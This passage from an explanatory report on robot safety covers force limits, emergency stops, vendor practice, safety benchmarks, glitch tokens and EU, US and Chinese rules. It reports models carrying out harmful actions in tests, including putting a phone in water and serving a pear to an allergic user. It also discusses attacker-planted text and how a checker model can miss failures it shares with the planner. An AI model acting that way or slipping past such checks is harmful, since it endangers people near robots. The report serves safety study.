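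| Contact with the chest | Force limit | Energy the padding can absorb | Highest speed | Peak force at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a wall behind them | 140 N | 1.4 J | 0.28 m/s | 7,000 N |
| Adult of 70 kg standing freely | 280 N | 2.8 J | 0.49 m/s | about 4,700 N |

At a brisk walking pace, the robot would exceed the limit 50 times over if the person were against a wall and 17 times over if they were in the open. The calculation is rough, because a real chest also gives way, which would allow a higher speed, while motors that keep pushing after contact would require a lower one. But it shows that padding alone can't make a walking humanoid safe, so the robot has to move very slowly near people or keep its distance.

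These limits protect workers, and the standard appears not to cover places open to the public (ISO, 2025). A child at a robot show would presumably need lower limits.

Limits on a machine's speed and force stop fast or forceful movements whatever glitch causes them, including a fault in the system that serves the model. They don't stop slow, gentle movements, and they may not account for the added danger when a robot is holding a knife.

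### Emergency stops and safe states

The last layer of protection is a person who can press an emergency stop button. This helps with failures that develop slowly enough for someone to notice, such as a loop or a long run that has gone off course. A person can't react in time to stop a sudden kick, though, and the button is useless if nobody is in the building. It also has to be within reach, which the controls were not in the incidents where staff wrestled with humanoids. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a trade event that the industry lacked even a basic stop button.

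The safest response to a stop button depends on the machine. A small floor robot should usually cut power to its motors and stay put, but a standing humanoid falls if it loses power. A category 1 stop avoids this by keeping the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. This requires a working balance controller, so the stop offers little protection if that controller is at fault.

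A car that stops where it is can block an ambulance, as Waymo's did, or cause rear-end collisions, as Baidu's reportedly did. Pulling over is better, but it requires a backup controller that can sense the road and steer. A robot arm that has pinned someone against a wall should release them rather than freeze. In a factory, a fuel valve should usually close on a fault and a cooling-water valve should open.

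Stopping can also leave a hazard behind. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) gives a running tap and a flammable object near a heat source as examples of hazards an agent has to deal with before it ends its task. A household robot that halts after turning on the stove could start a fire without exceeding any speed or force limit. The integrator therefore has to choose a safe state for each step of a task. For the stove, the integrator could install a timer that turns it off without the robot.

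### What Agility Robotics and Google DeepMind do

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that works in warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit gained protections over several versions. The third generation initially had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication failed, which created a new risk. The company later put a safety controller on board, which intervenes if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Digit now makes a category 1 stop if it loses communication, and the customer's staff have a control pendant.

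The Robot Report says Digit's safety controller is rated level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours on average. Agility didn't consider this enough, so every Digit at a customer's site works behind barriers. That fits the earlier ratings of d for a fenced arm and e for a humanoid among pedestrians.

Agility Robotics wants its next robot to work near people without barriers by keeping a safe distance. Software running on an Nvidia computer will detect people. If this software uses AI, proving a very low failure rate will again be difficult, but developers can test a detector with one fixed task much more easily than a model that takes any instruction. Agility gives no test results. Its criticism of rivals whose robots hit people during demonstrations is fair, though it has a commercial interest in making it.

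Google DeepMind sells models rather than whole robots, so its protection covers fewer layers. The model card for its small vision-language-action model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends adding a reasoning model to judge whether actions are sensible, low-level controllers to handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The integrator has to supply most of these.

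Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's latest reasoning model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. However, the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids safety-critical use where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read strictly, this would rule out using the model in most robots near people unless other safeguards prevent harm.

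The published timing results support the same conclusion. The new model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds when locating events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. If a robot took that long to notice an approaching person, the 1.4 metres in the example above would increase to about 4.5 metres.

Google DeepMind tests its models' understanding of physical danger with a benchmark called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. The best result was 84.3 percent agreement with the desired answers, from a model following written rules generated from real-world data.

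In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from US hospital injury reports. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the most likely injury in a written scene 92.3 percent of the time on average, but the top score for judging whether an action was safe was 74 percent. The models did worse with videos than with text, by 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5.

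In another test, the models received a robot's limits, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. They broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Training a Gemini robotics model on 200 more examples brought its violation rate below that of every major model tested.

Google's researchers wrote this benchmark and used Gemini to generate the scenes, so Gemini's smaller drop on videos is weak evidence of an advantage. The models tested are also a year old, and Hansen and Xu report significant gains since then. The low scores shared by all three companies' models are more informative, because a robot maker can't avoid them by changing supplier.

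### Actions that are gentle but wrong

The strongest argument against relying on physical limits is that some mistakes would not register as faults on any speed or force sensor. For example, a robot can hand someone the wrong bottle while moving slowly, touching nobody and stopping when it should.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely current models control a robot arm, using 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks involve inherently dangerous instructions, and some require a detour, such as carrying a drink around a laptop. Others involve sudden events, text planted by an attacker, or something the user mentioned earlier. On the real arm, Claude Opus 5.5 followed an instruction to put a phone into a bowl of water, and it served a pear to a user who had just mentioned a pear allergy. In simulation, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for someone who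 could take only one.

These were mistakes rather than glitches, but a glitch that made the model confuse two bottles would produce the same smooth movements.

This undermines the earlier assumption that protection prevents injury in 999 of every 1,000 glitches. The physical layers don't stop actions that are gentle but wrong. If 1 in 20 of the fleet's roughly 183 glitches a year leads to such an action, about nine a year will get through, however reliable the hardware is. Most might break a phone or spoil a meal, but a robot that handles medicine could kill someone.

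### A second model as a check

Zhu and colleagues propose a second model that reviews the first model's plans. It examines the instruction before the task begins and each action before the arm moves, using the current camera images. During a long movement, it checks again before the gripper opens or pours. Each approval covers only that task or action. The second model returns a safety score, and the software blocks anything that scores at or below a set threshold. Both models receive the same written safety rules.

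| Model controlling the arm | Harmful runs in simulation, before | With the check | Harmful runs on the real arm, before | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
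| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm here includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and the tasks are deliberately hazardous, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 21 percent. Across all runs on the real arm, though, the check reduced harmful runs from 22 of 65 to 5 of 65, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the check added less than 2 percent to run time in simulation and about half a cent to a run that cost 79 cents.

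The four models with no harmful runs on the real arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. All four failed the same two tasks, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In some of the runs with the check, the arm lifted and the model then declined to go on, which is probably how a failed run should end.

GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the table, and some of the remaining harm they caused came from unstable movement rather than bad decisions. Hardware force limits would help with that, so a second model can't replace them.

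The results also depend on the model working properly. In simulation, the initial check blocked only about half of the dangerous instructions, and the controlling model refused the rest. A glitching model can't be relied on to refuse anything. Zhu and colleagues report that over 99.9 percent of the actions the check approved for the two strongest GPT models were safe, partly because those models proposed few unsafe actions.

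A checker may also share the first model's weakness. One of Jindal and colleagues' pictures asked where a simple clamp could grip an object without the object rotating out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers, so a vote among models from three companies would have approved the action. The chance that a bad action gets through is

$$P(\text{planner errs}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{planner errs}).$$

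A model that checks another model's actions might miss 1 percent of bad actions on average, but miss half of the bad actions caused by a string that both models read. If there were 183 such glitches a year, about 91 would get through, rather than the two expected from the average rate.

There is some evidence against this worry. GPT-6 Luna caused harm in most of the simulated runs it controlled, but none of the 276 runs in which it checked GPT-6 Astra, a model from the same company, caused harm. Recognising a dangerous action may be much easier than controlling a robot arm. However, each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more checks, which would nearly double the length of a run. None of these tests used glitch tokens. A tester could put one into the instruction that both models receive and count how often the checker approves the result.

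### Restricted tasks, human confirmation and different kinds of checker

The simplest safeguard is to restrict what the robot can reach. If the medicine cabinet is locked, no glitch can make the robot hand over the wrong bottle. This works whatever causes the glitch and requires no knowledge of the model. But it also removes part of the reason for using a language model, which is that people can ask it for anything. That is a much bigger loss for a household robot than for a warehouse robot.

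A checker without a language model can preserve more of the robot's usefulness, and it doesn't share the model's blind spots. A barcode scanner can compare the code on a bottle with the prescription, and a scale can distinguish one pill from five. But these checks work only if somebody has recorded the right answer in advance, and nobody keeps a database of every object that shouldn't go into water.

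*From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system that translates a safety instruction into structured constraints, which a separate filter enforces at every step of the robot's movement. A person could inspect the constraints before the robot starts, and a later glitch in the planner wouldn't change them. The translation can still go wrong, however. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single filter trained to read the safety rule in plain language while the robot works. This is more flexible but riskier, because an odd string in the rule could confuse the filter too.

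Human confirmation is the most general safeguard, because people understand why someone with a pear allergy shouldn't be given a pear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a version of the ASIMOV benchmark that measures whether a model asks for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is useful for ordinary mistakes, but a glitching model may not register uncertainty. Ordinary software should therefore require confirmation before any action on a fixed list, such as handing over medicine or opening a steam valve.

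Having a central team confirm instructions is expensive. If 1 in 100 of the fleet's 5 million daily instructions needs approval and each approval takes 20 seconds, the company needs about 35 people working eight-hour shifts. If the model glitches once in 10 million instructions, the team would approve around 10 million legitimate requests for each one caused by a glitch, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. A shared trigger could also make many robots send requests at once, as happened with Waymo's cars.

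A nurse who confirms a few bottles a day for her own patients is in a much better position to catch a glitch, because she knows what each patient should get and has the bottle in front of her. She will probably catch the robot's ordinary mistakes as well.

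## Checking what the law, safety standards and licences require

The company that built the robot decides whether a nurse has to confirm each bottle, within the limits of laws, safety standards and licence terms. None of the main ones requires anyone to eliminate glitches. Most require the maker of a machine to reduce the risk of injury, but require little more than information from the developer of the language model.

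### The EU's rules for machines

The wording closest to MiguelDev's request is in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Its text, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023), requires a manufacturer to design a machine to "eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, to minimise all relevant risks". Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) gives the start date as 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists a correction that moved it to 20 January.

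The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury. For a robot arm, the hazard is the moving arm, and a glitch is only one possible cause of a wrong movement. A manufacturer can eliminate the hazard by fitting motors too weak to hurt anyone, even if the model still glitches often. Removing every glitch token would leave the hazard in place, because the model could still make ordinary mistakes.

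If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible, so it won't be barred from selling a robot just because no one can prove that the model has no glitch modes. But the requirements also cover foreseeable abnormal situations. Researchers have been publishing work on glitch tokens for several years, so a manufacturer could hardly call a glitch unforeseeable.

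These duties fall on whoever sells the machine under their own name or builds it for their own use, such as a warehouse company that assembles its own robots. They normally don't fall on the language model's developer, unless it sells software intended to perform a safety function. Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Gets A Body* warns that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model or builds it into a robot may take on the manufacturer's duties by making a substantial modification.

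The regulation excludes cars and many household appliances, so robotaxis fall under other laws. It also lets exhibitors show a robot that breaks the rules at a trade fair if a visible sign points this out. The exhibition must still include adequate measures to protect people, although the regulation doesn't specify who has to take them. A sign alone would therefore not have been enough if the humanoid that kicked a child in Xinjiang had performed in the EU.

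### Machine learning that protects people

According to a European Parliament summary, six categories of product need an assessment by an independent body. Two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components and the other covers systems built into machines, in both cases only if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A planner that performs no safety function falls outside both categories, even if it glitches badly.

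None of the regulation's 38 definitions covers "self-evolving". The term clearly applies to a robot that keeps learning while it works, but arguably not to a model with fixed weights, even if its developer replaces it every few months and it changes more than many robots that learn. *Mähroboter*, an article from the Austrian news outlet Heute, gives the example of a lawn mower that learns in use. The mower must never leave its working area, and the manufacturer can choose how to ensure this. So the rule requires the manufacturer to limit where a learning error can take the mower, but not to prevent the error.

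In their *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the independent assessments by at least 24 months. The ETUC, which represents European trade unions, opposed the delay and explains that it would have started only once the Commission had settled the topic in its official guide. The associations have a point, since it is hard to prepare for an assessment without knowing what it covers. But the delay would have removed independent checks from the part of a machine where a hidden fault is most dangerous. The EU's July 2026 amendments did not include the delay.

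### What the Omnibus changed

Those amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly concern the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify foreseeable risks, eliminate or reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 15, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. This describes glitches quite well, but "as possible" requires providers only to reduce them.

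The Omnibus postponed both articles. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

The change went further for machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026), Articles 9 and 15 no longer apply directly to machines. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety standards body KAN, describes this amendment as contentious and introduced at short notice. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect risk management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, among other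 things.

A robot could therefore be on sale for up to 18 months under the general machinery rules before any AI-specific ones apply. In the meantime, manufacturers may show that they comply by following standards written for the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Those standards are also late, which was one reason the AI-specific rules were postponed. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, on the state of science and technology. That arguably now includes cheap repairs for glitch tokens, so a manufacturer that skips them could struggle to justify it.

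*AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the move to separate rules for machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French workplace safety body EUROGIP, notes that the stated aim was to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. I think that is right but incomplete, because the choice of machines matters as much as the wording.

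The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. To be high-risk, the AI must be a product itself or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent assessment. Under the Omnibus, any AI whose malfunction would endanger people is a safety component, even if its maker sells it purely for automation. A planner that could steer a humanoid robot into a child would therefore count as one. But if the robot's speed limit and emergency stop contain no machine learning, the robot may not need an independent assessment, in which case its planner would not be high-risk.

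If that reading is correct, a robot falls outside the AI requirements as long as the model is kept out of its safety functions. This rewards a sensible design, but it also means that no AI-specific rule would cover wrong actions that are physically gentle.

### A duty to disclose failure modes, but not to robot makers

The Omnibus did create a disclosure duty that would suit glitches. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical access for testing and tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", which would include any known glitch tokens that haven't been repaired.

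A robot maker probably can't rely on this duty. It comes from Article 25 of the AI Act. The article no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission doesn't have to carry it over. Even where the duty does apply, a provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. However, the Act doesn't require them to list inputs that make a model fail.

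The Omnibus's ban on systems that generate fake intimate images comes closer to ruling out an output. If a system wasn't built to make such images, the ban applies only where they are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for glitches would cover a token that makes a model malfunction every time, but not a loop that nobody can reproduce.

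### Reliability levels and failure rates

Each required level in ISO 13849-1, from a to e, corresponds to a range of failure rates. Engineers also use safety integrity levels (SIL) from the related standards IEC 61508 and IEC 62061.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in continuous use | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
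| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A language model might seem able to reach one of these levels. If a robot takes 500 instructions a day and glitches once in every 10 million, it glitches about $2.1\times10^{-6}$ times an hour, which is within level c even if every glitch is dangerous.

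But the rate is only part of a level, and it describes random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear. For software, the standards require engineers to specify what each part must do, check it against the specification and control every change. Nobody can do this for billions of learned parameters. The glitch rate also depends on the input. In the earlier example of a warehouse that starts to stock a product called "fortawesome", each robot would glitch about 0.02 times an hour, which is 200 times the limit even for level a.

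ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in 2024. It classifies AI by how well existing safety methods apply to it and by whether it is part of a safety function. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements; its planned successor, TS 22440, is expected to set them. It is easier to keep a language model out of the safety function and certify the robot's speed limit than to certify the model itself.

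If the speed limit fails once in a million hours, the worst rate that level d allows, and the robot tests it every 24 hours, it is out of order about 0.0012 percent of the time. In the fleet of 10,000 robots with 183 glitches a year, a glitch would coincide with a failed speed limit about once in 450 years, provided that glitches don't cause the failures. Further work on the model would add little protection against fast movements, but it could still help a lot with gentle but wrong ones.

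### Standards for robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets out how to reduce the risks of industrial robots, with one part for their makers and another for the integrators who install them. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as servant robots and machines that carry people. It is more relevant to glitches because it deals with wrong decisions by autonomous robots, and requires that these decisions don't cause an unacceptable risk of harm. A robot's maker can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable, which the model's developer can help with, or by limiting their effects, which only the maker can do.

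A third standard, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It covers industrial robots that must actively balance and may fall over if someone cuts their power. None of the three standards clearly covers a humanoid that entertains shoppers, although that setting had the worst rating of the four compared earlier.

### The United States and China

The United States has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation, and no agency has to approve an ordinary robot before sale. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, but it can enforce employers' general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary unless a contract or a local rule requires it.

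The employer's duty protects workers but not diners near a dancing robot. For consumer products, companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Reporting helps after a fault has appeared, but MiguelDev wanted developers to act before then.

In China, the Product Quality Law requires products to be free of unreasonable dangers and to meet applicable national safety standards. This duty falls mainly on the robot's producer. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover model providers and require effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable. But they concern services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public, so they apply more clearly to what a robot says than to how it moves. Chinese authorities can also act through licences. The Straits Times reported that in 2026 they resumed issuing robotaxi licences after a long freeze.

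### What the developers' own terms allow

A developer's terms can be stricter than the law. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids uses that risk death or bodily harm, and its examples include operating heavy machinery. That policy already applied to Llama 2, the model OpenVLA is built on. The policy doesn't define heavy machinery, but an arm that lifts car doors probably qualifies, while a small arm on a laboratory table presumably doesn't.

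OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 don't ban robots, but they forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in listed areas, including critical infrastructure and product safety components. An integrator may therefore let an OpenAI model choose which box a robot lifts, but not let it decide without human review whether a person is too close. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets extra conditions for areas such as legal and medical advice but has no category for robots, which leaves the machine's safety to the customer.

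Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use of its latest robot reasoning model is the oddest of these terms, because the company develops that model specifically for robots.

A developer can reasonably refuse responsibility for machines it has never seen, but its terms with another company don't bind a passer-by whom a robot hits. Mondaq notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI as products, and that member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A court would still have to decide whether the model was defective, and a clear ban on use in machinery might help the developer's defence.

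### What the developer and the integrator can each do

The developer has the vocabulary, the weights and the training data, and one repair to the tokenizer benefits every customer. The developer can also publish the tokens it failed to repair and the prompts it used to test them. It can do this without knowing anything about the machines that will use the model.

Repeating the search at every integrator would waste fairly little money. Zhang and colleagues needed two and a half days on two A100s, which would cost about $240 at $2 an hour per chip, or $240,000 for a thousand integrators. Secrecy is a bigger problem than cost, because integrators can't search a closed model properly if the developer keeps its vocabulary secret.

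Only the integrator knows that valve 7 releases steam, that the corridor ends in a staircase, or that a school class walks through the building during the afternoon shift. The integrator also has the product catalogue and can fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning makes the developer's earlier test results unreliable.

Suppose a developer leaves 3,681 vocabulary entries unrepaired, as in the Qwen3.8-27B example. It sees no need to publish the list, because its terms forbid safety-critical use. It also assumes that any robot maker checks commands before the robot carries them out. The integrator checks only their format. It assumes that such a large company has fixed such a basic fault, and tests the robot with 200 ordinary instructions. Then a product with one of the 3,681 strings in its name arrives at the warehouse, and the robot takes a heavy crate to the wrong place.

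Running 20,000 product names through the tokenizer and comparing the results with the developer's list would have taken seconds. Neither the developer nor the integrator did this, because neither had both the catalogue and the list.

Developers might object that publishing a list of glitch tokens helps attackers. This objection is weak for an open-weight model, because attackers can search the vocabulary as easily as anyone else, but it is stronger for a closed model. Security researchers often report a software flaw to its maker first and tell the public once it is fixed. A developer could likewise wait to publish glitch tokens until it has fixed them. Until then, it could share them with integrators in confidence, although a list shared with a thousand companies would probably leak.

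### When a hosted model changes under a certified machine

An integrator that rents a model can test it thoroughly and then receive a different one. Some developers let customers request a fixed version, which keeps the weights the same, but the operator can change the serving software, as OpenAI did just before ChatGPT's failure in February 2024.

Daily tests can catch the more common faults. If an integrator sends the same 3,000 prompts every day and each uses 600 tokens, the test costs $1.80 a day at $1 per million tokens. Each day's test has a 99.9 percent chance of showing a fault that affects one request in 400, but only a 26 percent chance of showing one that affects one request in 10,000.

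A developer may also withdraw a fixed version while the robot is still in use. If each version is withdrawn after 18 months and the robot works for 12 years, it will need eight versions. Testing all eight with 30 million text trials would cost $144,000. Robot trials on the same scale would cost $100 million, so the integrator would be tempted to skip them.

The Machinery Regulation would rarely require the integrator to certify the robot again after a model update. A digital change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Suppose a new model glitches ten times as often, making the robot ten times as likely to hand someone the wrong bottle. The integrator probably planned for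 updates, and the existing speed limit still works, so the robot would keep its certificate.

The AI Act's rules for other products can discourage updates. If a company sells the first lift of a design before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that design without meeting the new duties until it changes the design significantly. The exemption gives the company a reason to keep an old language model with known glitches, because replacing it with a better one might count as a significant change.

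An integrator can avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it must then find and install every repair itself, and the model keeps its original glitches until it does. For a hosted model, the contract should require notice before any change to the weights or serving software, and access to the old version until the integrator has tested the new one.

Without such a contract, the integrator could face a recall over a change it didn't make. Under the Machinery Regulation, national authorities can require the withdrawal or recall of a machine that meets every safety requirement but still endangers people. That order would go to the machine's manufacturer, importer or distributor, not to the company that hosts the model.
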